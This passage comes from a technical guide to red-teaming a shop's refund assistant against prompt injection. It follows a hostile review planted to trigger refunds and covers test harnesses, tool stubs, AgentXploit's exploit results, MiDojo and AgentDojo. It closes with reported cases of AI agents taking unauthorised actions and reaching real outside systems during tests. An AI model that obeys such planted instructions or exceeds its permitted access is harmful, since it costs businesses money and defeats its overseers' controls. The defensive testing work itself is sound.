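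Microsoft handles this better in its Copilot connection. In *Source code for pyrit.prompt_target.websocket_copilot_target*, an empty reply or a wait longer than the timeout (60 seconds by default) raises an error instead of counting as an answer. Similarly, Promptfoo marks the remaining tests as errors when a run reaches its total time limit.

Discarding every error would also be wrong, because some errors come from a working defence. If the shop's input filter rejects an attack with the status code 403, the tester should record the attempt as a blocked attack. NeuralTrust, a vendor of testing software, has an option that treats the text in a known error response as the model's answer. If the application marks filtered replies in a response header, Promptfoo's adapter can pass that information on. The tester should find out before the run what each defence and each fault looks like from outside.

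It is better to run the tests slowly than to exempt them from the endpoint's rate limit. PyRIT lets the tester set a maximum number of requests per minute. Promptfoo's *Release Notes* list adaptive rate limiting among the additions of January 2026, and by default the tool retries a failed request up to four times, waiting longer each time. However, an automatic retry can send the same attack twice into one conversation if the connection fails after the shop's service has processed the attack but before the reply arrives.

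Timeouts can make the service look safer than it is. A refusal may take one model call, while a successful attack may need an order lookup, a review search and a refund. If the runner times out after 30 seconds, it may cut off more successful attacks than failed ones. The refund can also go through after the timeout, so the tester should check the order before deciding that the attack failed.

A blocked account is harder to classify. If the gateway locks the test customer out after ten attacks, it has stopped an attacker who has only one account. But the remaining probes never reached the assistant, and some might have succeeded as the first message from a new account. The tester should report the lockout as a finding and rerun those probes from another account.

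A control question catches many of these faults. After every 20 attempts, for example, the runner sends an ordinary question with a known answer, such as how many days customers have to return a purchase. If the assistant doesn't give the correct answer, 30, the tester examines every attempt since the last correct answer. The control question should use the same account as the attacks, or it won't detect that the account has been locked out.

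### State that survives a new session

A new session ID clears the conversation but may leave other data in place. If the first probe obtains a refund for the kettle, the second may fail because the shop has already refunded the order, and the runner would wrongly count this as resistance. Leftover data can also make the next attack easier, for example if the assistant remembers customers between conversations and has stored an earlier concession.

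In browser tests, the browser profile can also carry state from one probe to the next. Microsoft suggests keeping the profile so that the tester stays logged in, but it can preserve other session data too. Using a new test customer and a new order for each probe avoids most of these problems. If that takes too long, the tester can run the probes in a different sequence the second time. If a probe succeeds only when it comes early, leftover state is a likely reason.

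### Tool calls that the reply leaves out

Even when a service sends more than the reply, the adapter may drop the extra data. PyRIT's request to Copilot allows message types such as internal search queries, search results and confirmation cards, but only the final answer reaches the scorer.

At the shop, the tester can check the test customer's order page for a refund after each attempt, without access to the inside of the service. But the page doesn't show refund calls that the harness blocked, so an attempt in which the model obeyed the review looks the same as one in which it ignored it. The shop is safe in both cases, but if a later release removed the delivery-date check, it would stay safe only when the model ignored the review.

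### Staging or production

Many companies run a staging environment, a separate copy of the service where they test changes before release. The tester can plant hostile reviews there without exposing customers to them, and the shop can restore the data between runs. A successful attack also does less damage if the copy has no connection to real payments or email.

Results from a staging copy apply to production only as far as the two match. Staging may run a cheaper model to save money, contain five reviews where production has thousands, use outdated filter settings, or lack the gateway altogether. EchoLeak depended on the list of domains that the browser rules allowed and on the behaviour of one service on that list. A staging copy on another domain could easily have had a different list, and testers might then have missed the flaw or reported a leak that production would have blocked.

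Giving the tester access can also change the path that test requests take, as an exemption from rate limits does. For tests of private endpoints, Palo Alto Networks' *REST API or Streaming or WebSocket Connection Method* describes a fixed network address that the customer's infrastructure team must allow. Allowing that address may also turn off other checks at the gateway.

The shop will probably need both environments. It can run the full set of probes on staging, then repeat a few on production, using test accounts and a limit on the value of any refund. These should include attacks that succeeded on staging, to see whether they also work on production, and some that only a filter stopped, in case production has different filter settings. Before comparing the results, the tester should record the model version, system prompt, filter settings and list of tools in each environment, because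 a difference in success rates is hard to explain without this record.

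## Running the application's own code inside the test

The shop can also test the assistant without running it as a service. For an in-process test, the tester needs the assistant's source code, the libraries it depends on and access to the model, but no public address. The tester usually needs a developer's help to set this up, but can then record any step of the run, including the blocked refund calls that an endpoint tester doesn't see.

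A runner can start the code by calling its entry function, sending it web requests in memory, attaching to its agent framework, or redirecting an agent's model calls. Test suites often combine these methods.

### Calling the entry function

Somewhere in the shop's code, a function takes a customer's message and returns the assistant's reply. The web server calls this function, `handle_message`, after the login check, and a test runner can call it too. The pseudocode below runs the hidden-review probe once, with stubs in place of the payment service and the review database:

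```python
def run_hidden_review(hostile_review):
    app = shop.build_app(payments=StubPayments(), reviews=StubReviews())
    customer = app.add_customer()
    order = app.add_order(customer, "kettle", delivered_days_ago=60)
    app.reviews.add("kettle", hostile_review)
    with record_steps(app) as trace:
        reply = app.handle_message(customer, "It leaks. Do other buyers say so?")
    delivered = hostile_review in trace.model_inputs()
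    attempted = trace.has_call("issue_refund", order)
    refunded = app.payments.has_refund(order)
    return reply, delivered, attempted, refunded
```

The production server assembles the assistant with the same `build_app` function but passes in the real services. The returned values distinguish outcomes that can look identical in the reply. If `delivered` is false, the review never reached the model, so the attempt doesn't show that the model resisted. If the review arrived but `attempted` is false, the model didn't act on it. If `attempted` is true and `refunded` is false, the delivery-date check or some other code stopped the refund. If `attempted` and `refunded` are both true, the shop would have lost money.

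If the application shortens reviews before adding them to the prompt, a search for the full text will fail, so the tester should search for a distinctive phrase instead.

Red-teaming tools have adapters for calls like this. Promptfoo's is a custom provider, a Python file with a function that receives the attack and returns the output or an error. An example in Promptfoo's *How to red team LLM Agents* calls only the part of an application that selects a tool, and returns that tool's name. Such a component test helps find the weak step, but it doesn't run the selected tool or any later permission check that might block it. The shop's provider would call `handle_message` to test the whole assistant.

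Microsoft's AI Red Teaming Agent, which uses attacks from PyRIT, accepts a callback, a function it calls to send each attack. Testers can therefore scan an application before it is deployed. In their conference talk *AI Red Teaming Agent*, Arkalgud and Kanazawa (2025) used a document-search application on a local machine as the target.

The simplest callback takes and returns a string. A longer version in Microsoft's *Run AI Red Teaming Agent locally (preview)* receives the whole conversation, but the sample code extracts only the latest message. That was harmless while the tool supported only single-turn attacks. Microsoft's *AI Red Teaming Agent* now lists multi-turn attacks, and a tester who copies the old sample would lose the earlier turns of each attack.

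Running the shop's real code also doesn't make the probes relevant to the shop. By default, the local version of Microsoft's tool generates 10 prompts for each of four kinds of harmful content (violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm), and none of the 40 is a refund request. Microsoft (2025) later announced tests for risks specific to agents, including prohibited actions and exposure of sensitive data.

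The red-teaming module from Strands Agents, an open-source agent framework, suits the refund assistant better. Strands Agents' *Red teaming* includes a risk category for tool calls beyond the agent's authority, such as a refund over the allowed limit. Another category covers actions that the tools allow but company policy forbids, such as splitting a request to get around a limit.

In Strands Agents' *Red teaming quickstart*, the tester writes an "agent factory", a function that builds the agent. A generator reads the agent's system prompt and tool list, infers which categories apply and writes attack goals for each. The module tries every goal with every chosen attack strategy and builds a fresh agent for each attack. By default, it runs five attacks at a time. A judge scores the conversation together with the tool calls. The tester can save the goals and strategies in a file and run them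 again after a code change.

If the target crashes, the module counts the attack as neither a breach nor a successful defence, according to Strands Agents' *Scoring attacks*. This avoids one of the errors that made a broken endpoint look secure.

Crescendo, a strategy that starts with harmless messages and escalates over several turns, has a default that could still make the shop's results misleading. Strands Agents' *Attack strategies* explains that it normally stops as soon as the agent calls any tool, even a read-only one. The shop's assistant looks up the order almost immediately, so the attack would end before it had escalated. The tester can turn this rule off, but Crescendo might then continue past a refund, or rewind the conversation to before the refund, which doesn't return the money. Turning the rule off is safe when the refund tool calls a stub.

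LangWatch's *Red Teaming* describes attacks that start from pytest or vitest, common test tools for Python and JavaScript. Developers can therefore run them wherever they run their other tests, including alongside functional tests in an automated build.

### Sending web requests in memory

Calling `handle_message` directly skips the shop's web layer, which parses the request, reads the login token, finds the right session and formats the response. The tester can include the web layer in the test without opening a network connection.

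Many Python web applications follow the Asynchronous Server Gateway Interface (ASGI), a standard for how a web server passes requests to an application. An ASGI application is an object that the server calls, so a test client can call it in the server's place. The client passes the application a description of the request, including its method, path and headers, along with one function for reading the body and another for sending the response. It then turns whatever the application sends into an ordinary response object. The application runs its usual routing, validation and middleware (code that wraps every request, such as a login check).

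At the shop, the tester sends the customer's message to the chat path with a test customer's token. This test can expose a fault in the web layer that connects the test customer to another customer's session, which a direct call to `handle_message` can't. The request has the same headers and body as in an endpoint test, so the tester can reuse most of the endpoint adapter. In the pseudocode, only the line that sends the message changes.

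Shortcuts in test tools can remove an application's defences. Some test clients run the application's start-up code only if the tester asks for it, so a filter that loads at start-up may be missing. Web frameworks also let tests override parts of the application, and developers often replace the login check with a function that always returns the same user. This saves time in a functional test, but it means that an attack that depends on confusing two customers faces no login check.

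### Attaching to the agent framework

An agent framework supplies the loop that calls the model and runs the tools, so it is a natural place to record both. Many frameworks let developers register functions, called hooks, that run before or after each model or tool call. The tester registers hooks that copy the data they receive, starts the application as usual and sends the probe. The hook before a tool call receives the tool's name and arguments, and the hook after it receives the result.

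Some hooks can also change the data. The tester could add the hostile instruction to the review tool's result as it returns, without needing a review database. This quickly shows how the model reacts, but like the fake tool result in a prompt-only test, it skips the review search and any moderation.

*Agentic Radar*, an open-source scanner published by splx-ai, has a test mode that takes the path of the script that starts an agent. The tool launches the script, "injects itself into the agentic workflow", and runs attacks that test for prompt injection, leaks of personal data, harmful content and fake news. Testers can add their own attacks in a file that gives the input and describes what counts as success. A judge uses that description to assess the output.

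The test mode works only with OpenAI's Agents framework, while the tool's static scan, which reads code without running it, covers five frameworks. The test results list each agent's input and output but not its tool calls, so a blocked refund could still go unnoticed. Because the tool passes its attacks directly to the agent, a filter in the shop's web layer probably wouldn't run.

The tool that records a run can also be separate from the one that attacks the application. OpenTelemetry is an open standard for recording a program's steps as "spans" that other tools can collect. Arize, a monitoring company, shows how to record calls made through OpenAI's library with a few added lines of code. Promptfoo can collect spans and give its judge a summary of the run. But Promptfoo warns that the application has to emit spans for its own tools and filters, and that a narrow span filter can leave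 out the evidence. A trace with no refund call is therefore weak evidence that no refund was made, unless the tester has already seen the same tracing setup record a legitimate one.

### Redirecting the model calls

Sometimes the tester wants to leave the agent unchanged, perhaps because another company wrote it. Inspect, an open-source evaluation framework from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), has a bridge for this purpose. UK AISI's *Agent Bridge* describes two versions of the bridge.

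To test a Python agent, the tester sets its model name to "inspect" and runs it inside the bridge. When the agent calls the model through OpenAI's, Anthropic's or Google's Python library, the bridge intercepts the request, sends it to the model chosen for the test, records the exchange and returns the answer. The agent then runs its tools and continues its loop.

The other version runs the agent in a sandbox, an isolated container, and works with agents written in any language. The tester changes the address for the agent's model requests to that of a small proxy inside the container, which relays each request to Inspect. Meridian Labs' *Claude Code* runs Anthropic's coding agent this way.

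Each model request contains the results of earlier tool calls, so the record would show the hostile review and the refund call that followed it. But Inspect doesn't run the agent's own tools, so the record contains only what the agent reports about them. If a bug in the shop's harness adds "refund issued" to the conversation after a failed payment, the record will contain the same mistake, so the tester still has to check the payment stub.

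By default, the bridge keeps the system prompt and tool definitions but drops the agent's temperature, reply limit and reasoning settings, because the agent's developer may have chosen them for a different model. This default makes sense for comparing models, but it could badly distort the results for a team testing its own deployment, since turning on reasoning roughly doubled the attack success rate on Qwen3-8B. The `forward_generation_config` option passes the agent's settings on, although settings in Inspect's own model configuration still take precedence.

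Model names also need attention. Suppose the shop's input filter uses a small, cheap model. In the sandbox version, if the bridge doesn't recognise that model's name, it sends the filter's requests to the main model under test and logs a warning. The filter might then perform better or worse than it does in production. The tester can avoid this by mapping the small model's name to the right model. UK AISI's *Changelog* (2026) lists several bridge fixes in a single release, so it's worth recording the Inspect version with the results.

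The Python version runs the agent and its tools with access to the host machine's network and files, and UK AISI warns against using it with a model that may try to bypass controls. Probes can make an otherwise well-behaved model try to bypass them too. An ordinary in-process test of an agent that can run commands or edit files therefore carries a similar risk, and the whole test process should run in a sandbox.

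### What the tester can see

The tester can check the assembled prompt, which is the input the model received, to see whether the 30-day rule was still there after the application dropped older text to make room. The retrieved passages show whether the review search returned the hostile review, and whether its instruction survived any shortening. Without this information, the tester could spend days rewording an attack that never reached the model.

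A refund call's arguments include the order and the amount, so the tester can tell an attack targeting the kettle order from a harmless call for another order. The permission decision matters even when the refund fails. The defence worked if the harness rejected the call because the order was too old, but if the model left out a required field, the next attempt might succeed.

The test must run the application's real permission check. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* cautions that roles and permissions in PyRIT-based tests are simulated and not enforced by any system control. Stating the user's role in the message, as in NVISO's chatbot, tests only whether the model obeys. Calling `handle_message` with an ordinary customer's account also tests the code that checks permissions.

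Exceptions are easy to mistake for refusals. For example, an assistant may reply "Sorry, I can't help with that" because its refund tool crashed. An in-process runner can record the exception even if the application catches it and returns an apology.

Conventional security has a similar technique, interactive application security testing (IAST). An IAST tool adds sensors to a running application, often by modifying its code as it loads. While people or automated tests use the application, the sensors follow data from each request and report any that reaches a dangerous operation, such as a database query, without suitable checks. The report can include the responsible line of code, which a scanner can't find from the application's responses alone.

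A language model makes this tracking harder. An IAST sensor can follow a customer's text into a database query because the program copies it from one variable to the next. But the model produces new text from the whole prompt, so the sensor can't trace a refund call to either the review or the customer's complaint. The tester can estimate the review's effect by running the same request many times with and without the hostile instruction and comparing how often the refund call appears. Once the model has produced the call, the call's arguments are ordinary data again, and the sensor can follow them to the payment service.

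### What the test skips or changes

An in-process run usually lacks the gateway, so it can report attacks that the gateway would have stopped. Likewise, if production blocks connections to unknown addresses but the test machine doesn't, an attack that sends data to an outside server may succeed only in the test.

Differences in secrets and configuration can make a test miss real vulnerabilities or report ones that don't exist in production. A test key for the payment service might lack permission to make refunds, so an attack that would work in production fails in the test. The system prompt may come from a settings database that staff can edit, while the source code contains an old default. A test without access to that database would run the application's code with the old default instead of the prompt used for customers' requests.

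Tests also tend to avoid concurrent requests. Even when Strands runs five attacks in parallel, it gives each its own agent, so one attack can't affect another. If the production server shares one agent between customers, this isolation hides any bug that leaks one customer's conversation to another. Two simultaneous refund requests might also both pass a check before either refund is recorded. To find these bugs, the tester has to build the application once, as production does, and send it overlapping requests from different accounts.

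Developers often add a flag that disables emails, rate limits or a slow moderation service during tests, and a test tool may set that flag automatically. Before the first run, the tester should search the code for such flags and write down what each one disables. If a flag turns off the shop's input filter, the run may produce many false alarms.

### When the wrapper rebuilds the agent

The function that connects the test runner to the application can bypass the production code path without causing an error. Documentation often uses placeholder code for this function. Microsoft's sample callback returns the same refusal to every attack. Arize's sends its own system prompt to GPT-4o-mini and includes a comment that readers should insert their own model or agent.

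A developer in a hurry might set up the test by pasting in the shop's system prompt and tool list. The test then runs a second agent, which resembles the real one at first. A month later, someone gives the production assistant a tool for changing a customer's delivery address. The copy doesn't have that tool, so attacks that try to misuse it can't succeed, and the tests keep passing.

An agent factory can have the same problem. Strands Agents calls the factory the single source of truth for how to build the target, but the factory in its example contains the system prompt and builds the agent itself. For the shop, this is true only if production builds its agent with the same function. The safest factory is a single line that calls `build_app`.

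A wrapper can also turn the test into an endpoint test. The custom target in Microsoft's workshop exercise *Task 02* is a Python script that sends an HTTP request to an agent that is already running.

The tester can check for a rebuilt agent by sending the same harmless question through the staging service and the in-process test, then recording and comparing the requests each sends to the model provider. Dates and identifiers will differ, but any difference in the system prompt, tool definitions, conversation history or settings needs an explanation.

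A marker gives a faster check. Strands Agents suggests detecting leaks by putting a unique string in the agent's instructions and searching the replies for it. The shop can adapt this by adding a release number to its production prompt and having the runner stop if the number is missing from the recorded model request. This confirms which prompt the test used, but not which code ran after the model call.

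To check that the test runs the production code, the tester can change that code and see whether the result changes. In a private copy of the production source, they raise the refund limit from 30 days to 90, then run the delivery-date check on the kettle order. They do this through the test's refund tool rather than by asking the model, which might refuse the refund for other reasons. The refund should now go through. If it still fails the check, the test is using other code or configuration. A coverage tool, which lists the lines that ran, can also confirm that an attempted refund reached the delivery-date check, but not that the check used production's settings.

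The shop should repeat these checks with every release, because a wrapper that was correct when someone wrote it can drift later.

### From source code to a working attack

All these methods assume that the tester already knows what to attack, but source access can also help find targets. *AgentXploit* (Liang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that reads an agent's source code, looks for routes from an attacker's input to a dangerous operation, and then tries them on a running copy. The copy runs in its own container and receives attacks through its normal interface, so this stage resembles a private endpoint test, except that the source code has provided a list of places to attack.

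An "Analyzer" agent maps the repository, keeps a queue of places to investigate and writes its evidence to a report outside the model's context, so that earlier findings aren't lost during a long search. For each suspected route, it records where the hostile text enters, which operation it could reach, the relevant lines of code and the conditions that must hold. An "Exploiter" agent turns these records into attacks and revises them after failures. A separate program, which neither agent controls, checks whether the damage occurred.

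The researchers tested the system on 72 known vulnerabilities from 12 open-source agent projects. In 59 cases, the attack enters directly, for example through an API. In the other 13, it enters through content that the agent reads later, like the hidden review. They also tested each stage separately, and compared the whole system with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, using the same underlying model. The figures are averages of three runs:

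| Test | Direct (59) | Indirect (13) | All (72) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyzer alone finds the route | 74.6% | 59.0% | 71.8% |
| Exploiter alone succeeds, given a description of the flaw | 91.5% | 71.8% | 88.0% |
| AgentXploit from start to finish | 59.3% | 59.0% | 59.3% |
| Codex, default token budget | 40.7% | 28.2% | 38.4% |
| Codex, matched token budget | 48.0% | 38.5% | 46.3% |

Finding the route was the larger obstacle. In the first run, AgentXploit failed on 29 vulnerabilities, and in 20 of them the Analyzer hadn't reported the right route. Those 20 included all five failures on indirect attacks. With 13 indirect cases, one success changes the rate by 7.7 percentage points, so the pattern for those attacks is tentative.

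One of the vulnerabilities shows that reading the right file isn't enough. AutoGPT, an early open-source agent, had a function that copied code repositories and inserted the user's GitHub key into the web address. The function accepted any secure address, so an attacker who could influence which address the model chose could receive the key. The Analyzer recorded the whole route between the address and the key, whereas Codex opened the file but didn't connect the two.

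Token budget explains part of AgentXploit's lead over Codex. By default, Codex used about 30,000 tokens per task, against 108,000 for AgentXploit, and 92 of the 216 Codex runs ended because Codex declared the job finished without a successful attack. Liang and colleagues then gave Codex the same token limit as AgentXploit for each task and told it to continue until it succeeded or ran out. Codex still used only 76,000 tokens on average, so this comparison equalizes the limit but not actual use. They also acknowledge that the systems differ in their tools and prompts, and that the experiment doesn't isolate the benefit of passing a written record from one agent to the other.

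Success rates differed widely between projects. AgentXploit exploited 19 of the 22 vulnerabilities from GPT_Academic in the first run. Of the 50 from other projects, it exploited 24 and Codex exploited 14. The vulnerabilities were public, so remembering them could have helped both systems. When the researchers renamed functions, removed comments and moved files in 20 of the tasks, the Analyzer's success rate fell only from 71.7% to 68.3%, which suggests it wasn't simply recognising familiar code.

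Someone also has to sort through the reports. The researchers checked all five routes that the Analyzer suggested for one project. Two were valid and in scope, one was a security problem outside the benchmark's target, and two were wrong. Five suggestions from one project are too few to estimate the false alarm rate. Across all the projects, the system found eight more vulnerabilities that didn't count towards its score but would be useful to a developer.

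### Source access and the real attacker

A customer can't read the shop's source code, so an attack that depends on it may seem unrealistic. *Agentic Red Teaming* (Fogel, 2026) argues that the most important risks surface only when testers attack the full system as a real attacker would, through the user interface. Fogel also wants testers to see how the application manages the model's context, so he accepts the use of inside information as long as the attack itself goes through the interface.

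Liang and colleagues let their agents read the source code, but count an exploit only if it goes through the interface open to an attacker. Reading or changing the target's protected data directly doesn't count. At the shop, the tester might learn from the code that the review tool returns the five newest reviews, and so post the hostile one last. That would count, because any reviewer could do the same by luck or patience without seeing the code. Writing the instruction straight into the prompt would break the rule.

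This makes a successful attack credible, but the success rate doesn't estimate how often outsiders would succeed, because they would have to find the route themselves. They might also face defences that the test left out. When the researchers checked seven successful attacks against ten common firewall rules, four triggered at least one rule, so a gateway with those rules might have blocked them.

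Tracing can also give the attack generator information that no customer has. By default, when tracing is on for a red-team run, Promptfoo gives a summary of the trace to compatible attack strategies as well as to the judge. If the summary shows that a filter blocked one wording and a permission check blocked another, a strategy can adjust its next attack accordingly. For a first test from an outsider's position, Promptfoo recommends turning this off for the attack strategies. The judge can still receive the trace.

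An experiment on AgentDojo, a benchmark that specifies where hostile text enters, roughly measures how much such feedback helps. With up to 50 rounds of revision, the Exploiter succeeded in 79.2% of cases when it received the target's reply and a trace, and in 69.1% when it learned only whether the attack had worked. A real attacker would normally see the reply, so the trace alone probably adds less than the full 10 points.

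Crescendo can also rewind the conversation to before a refusal, which a customer can't do because they can't delete the refusal from the shop's session store. If an attack succeeds only after a rewind, the tester should replay the remaining messages in a fresh session at the endpoint before reporting that a customer could carry out the attack.

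## Replacing tools, data and accounts safely

If that replayed attack works at the live endpoint, the shop's payment service sends real money to the test customer. It may also trigger a confirmation email to her and a courier booking to collect the kettle, and someone at the shop has to undo each step. An in-process test can do the same damage if the application starts with its production settings, because the refund tool can reach the payment service from any machine that has the right key.

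A trace doesn't prevent any of this. Yuan, Su and Zhao (2026), who built a firewall for agents' tool calls, point out that recording a call after it has run can't stop its side effects.

Testers therefore put harmless replacements behind the tools. Every replacement makes the test somewhat less realistic, because the model's next step depends on what the tool returns. If a fake payment service accepts a refund that the real one would reject, the tester reports a loss the shop would never suffer. If the fake returns an error when the real service would have paid the refund, the tester misses a vulnerability.

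### Five replacements for the refund tool

The simplest stub records each refund call and always returns the same reply, such as "refund accepted". It takes minutes to build and is enough to show whether the hidden review led the model to request a refund. But it doesn't check the request. If the model requests a $400 refund on a $40 kettle, the stub accepts it, while the real payment service would normally refuse.

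The tester can get more realistic replies by recording the payment service's answers to real requests, removing customers' personal data and playing the answers back. Recordings keep the exact fields and error messages, which developers tend to simplify when they write a stub. However, they cover only past requests, and attacks tend to produce new ones. If the assistant asks for an unusual amount, no recording matches, and the resulting error may end the attack for a reason unrelated to the shop's defences. Recordings also go out of date. An order that arrived 20 days before the recording will be over the 30-day limit less than two weeks later, and the honest refund requests in the test set will start to fail.

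A language model can also simulate the tool. It receives the tool's description, the current call and the earlier calls, and writes a plausible reply. This handles requests that nobody foresaw, and the tester can add a new tool just by describing it. But the simulated payment service may approve a refund that the real one would reject, or contradict its own earlier reply. If the assistant copies the hostile instruction into the refund's "reason" field, the simulator may also follow it and approve the refund. The tester should repeat any successful attack with a more faithful replacement before reporting it.

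Many payment companies offer a test mode, a sandboxed copy of their service that runs much of the real software with pretend money. The shop can do the same for its own order system by running a copy in a sealed container. A copy can preserve the service's rules and its record of earlier refunds, but it takes work to keep up to date, and a test mode may leave out fraud checks. The tester also needs to check where the copy sends its messages, since a pretend refund can still trigger a real email.

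The last option is to keep the real tools and put an interception layer in front of them. At the shop, the layer could pass order lookups to the real order service and hold back refund calls. The assistant then works with real orders and reviews, but no money moves. The layer should let through only calls on an approved list. If the shop instead listed the calls to hold back, a new tool for issuing store credit would reach real accounts as soon as a developer added it.

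The replacements differ most when an attack continues after the first refund:

| Replacement | Second refund call for the same kettle | Order lookup after the first refund |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed reply | The stub accepts it again | The order still looks unrefunded, unless the tester updates it |
| Recorded replies | The player repeats the first answer or finds no match | The order has its status from the day of the recording |
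| Model-simulated tool | The reply varies, especially if the simulator doesn't receive the first call | The order may show a refund with an invented date or amount |
| Sandboxed copy | The copy normally rejects it, as production would | The order shows the refund, if the order system is connected to the copy |
| Real tool behind an interception layer | The layer holds it back and returns whatever the tester programmed | The real order service shows no refund, unless the layer alters its reply |

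A single test can mix these methods. The shop might use payment test mode for refunds, a fixed reply for the email tool and an interception layer for the review search.

### Canned replies from the model

Developers often replace the model as well in unit tests, which check small pieces of code. The software company Red Hat says these tests catch faults in the code around the model, such as in how it retries failed calls or assembles the prompt. They can't test the model's decisions, because the developer wrote the replacement's responses in advance.

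A canned reply that always contains a refund call for the 60-day-old kettle is a good test of the delivery-date check, since the harness has to read the call and refuse it every time. But the call would be the same whether the review was friendly, hostile or missing, so an attack success rate from this test would reflect only what the developer put in the canned reply.

### MiDojo

In August 2026, Red Hat announced MiDojo, an open-source framework that attacks an agent through an interception layer of fake tools placed between the agent and the real ones. Each fake tool can forward a call to the real tool, insert an attack into the reply, capture the agent's action, or do any combination of these.

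MiDojo provides fake tools in the form that the agent already expects, so the tester can connect them without changing the agent's code. It provides a stand-in server for agents that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools, and a fake plug-in for agent software that accepts plug-in tools.

To test the hidden review, the shop would need three fake tools. The fake order lookup forwards each call and returns the real answer. The fake review search also forwards the call, but adds the hostile review to the real ones. The fake refund tool captures the call and returns an acceptance. The tester doesn't have to post the review where real customers could find it, but the test skips the shop's moderation, just as it would with a hook that alters the tool's result.

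Testers also need to know which checks the fakes replace. The shop's harness checks the delivery date before it calls the refund tool, so the check still runs when the tool is fake. If the check were inside the refund tool, the fake would replace it along with the payment, and every refund request would look like a successful attack.

Each evaluation pairs an ordinary task with an attacker's goal and scores the agent on security (whether it resisted the attack) and utility (whether it completed the task). Here the task is to tell the customer whether other buyers' kettles leaked. An assistant that reads the reviews, including the hostile one, and then refuses to answer her would pass on security and fail on utility. Red Hat lets the tester decide how to weigh the two scores, since some teams will accept a less useful agent when the stakes are high.

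MiDojo also checks whether the attack reached the agent, and marks the run "not applicable" if it didn't. Suppose the assistant searches the reviews in 30 of 50 runs and requests the refund in 6 of those. The attack success rate is then 20% among the runs where the model received the hostile review. The shop may also want the 12% figure for all 50 runs, because it is closer to how often a customer's question would lead to a refund request.

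*MiDojo*, a poster abstract by Pandraju, Maniloff and colleagues for the security conference DEF CON, distinguishes three routes for an attack: the user's prompt, a compromised data source and a hijacked tool response. MiDojo can collect evidence from sources ranging from a simple record in memory to a sandboxed container, so it can detect an attack that leaves no trace in the agent's reply. The attacks come from a library organised by OWASP's categories of threats to agents, and testers can add garak's probes. The library is separate from the tasks, so a team can update its attacks without changing what it tests.

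Both descriptions come from MiDojo's makers and contain no measurements, so it is unclear how many vulnerabilities this approach finds that a simulation would miss.

### AgentDojo's simulated environments

MiDojo's planted attacks and paired scores come from *AgentDojo* (2024), a benchmark that, unlike MiDojo, simulates the agent's whole environment. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes AgentDojo's four settings: an office with email and a calendar, a bank, a travel booking service and a Slack workspace. The agent's tool calls read and change the simulated data, and the hostile text sits where untrusted text would naturally appear, such as in the body of an email.

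After each run, a program checks the simulated data to see whether the attack achieved its goal, such as transferring money. AgentDojo also gives the agent the attacker's goal as an ordinary user request. If the agent can't complete it even then, a failed injection isn't good evidence that the agent resists injections.

The original paper reports 97 tasks and 629 security test cases. The 2026 paper reports over 900 combinations, presumably because the benchmark has grown.

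Red Hat objects that AgentDojo makes developers rebuild the agent's environment inside the framework, so they test a copy. This is a serious drawback for the shop, because the copy might lack the delivery-date check or a recently added tool. But a simulation also gives every model the same emails and bank accounts, whereas the reviews that MiDojo forwards from a live shop change from week to week. AgentDojo is therefore better for comparing models or published defences, and MiDojo is better for testing one company's agent before release.

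Simulations are also becoming more demanding. *StepGuard* (2026) uses AgentDyn, a newer benchmark with shopping tasks, longer sequences of steps and some helpful instructions from third parties. Without the helpful instructions, a defence could score well by ignoring every instruction in a tool result. A customer would want to see, for instance, a review that tells buyers to descale the kettle before first use.

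### Resetting state and limiting damage

Testers should reset the replacement data between probes, or a refund made during one attack will affect the next. The most reliable method is to start each probe from the same saved copy of the data and delete the environment afterwards. The copy has to include everything the application can change: orders, conversations, reviews, stored memories and any queue of unsent emails. A saved delivery date becomes outdated, just as a recording does, so the test should set the date to 60 days before the run. Before sending the attack, the test should also confirm that the kettle order is still unrefunded.

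The saved copy can also contain marker data, such as an invented street name for another customer, which works like a unique string in the agent's instructions. Using a different marker in each database shows where a leak came from, and changing the markers for every run keeps an old leak from looking like a new one. Markers can also reveal access that should be impossible. For example, the shop could put one in its staff payroll table, which the refund assistant has no reason to read. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* lists this among the methods that three US agencies recommend for detecting agents outside their intended limits.

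Test identities should belong entirely to the shop, because messages the assistant sends to an invented email address at a real company's domain could reach a stranger. Each test account should have only the permissions its probes need. *Securing AI testing environments*, guidance from the Australian government, recommends credentials that expire quickly and that operators can revoke.

Spending needs a limit for the whole run as well as for each transaction. With only a $40 limit per refund, 500 successful probes could still cost $20,000. The payment service or the interception layer should enforce both limits, because a limit in the system prompt depends on the model that the attack is trying to manipulate. The Australian guidance also warns against relying solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards, and it advises teams to test their emergency shutdown before they need it.

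The test network should block all connections except those to an approved list of addresses, which for the shop might include the model provider, the test databases and the payment company's test mode. The tester should log every blocked connection, since an attempt to contact an unknown server may be the only sign that an attack worked. These restrictions also act as defences, so if the shop's production network is less strict, an attack that was blocked in the test may succeed against real customers. Belio (2026), in *Testing infrastructure red teaming with abliterated models*, ran 91 adversarial prompts against an OpenClaw agent in each of three configurations that differed in how much they were hardened.

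Single-use environments and approved network lists also appear in NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). Its ten voluntary practices are mainly for organisations that test highly capable agents with little supervision. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* notes that unauthorised payments are among the agencies' examples of a control incident, but only if nobody instructed the agent to make them. A refund that the hidden review caused would fall outside this definition because an attacker gave the instruction, but the controls are still useful to the shop.

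### Tests that reached real organisations

Between July and October 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 cases of unauthorised actions by agents in training or testing, according to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a security company's executive. About half reached an outside party. The best-known cases happened during tests of hacking ability, in which models were told to break into simulated targets, often with some safeguards turned off. A refund assistant is much less dangerous, but several of the mistakes behind these cases could happen in any test environment.

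Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) reports on a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude models gained access to real systems, at three organisations in total. Anthropic had told the models in the prompt that they had no internet access, but the test environment provided by the testing company Irregular was connected to the internet. The two companies had misunderstood each other about the set-up, and neither noticed until the review. A simple precaution is to try to open an outside web page from inside the test environment before every run and check that it fails.

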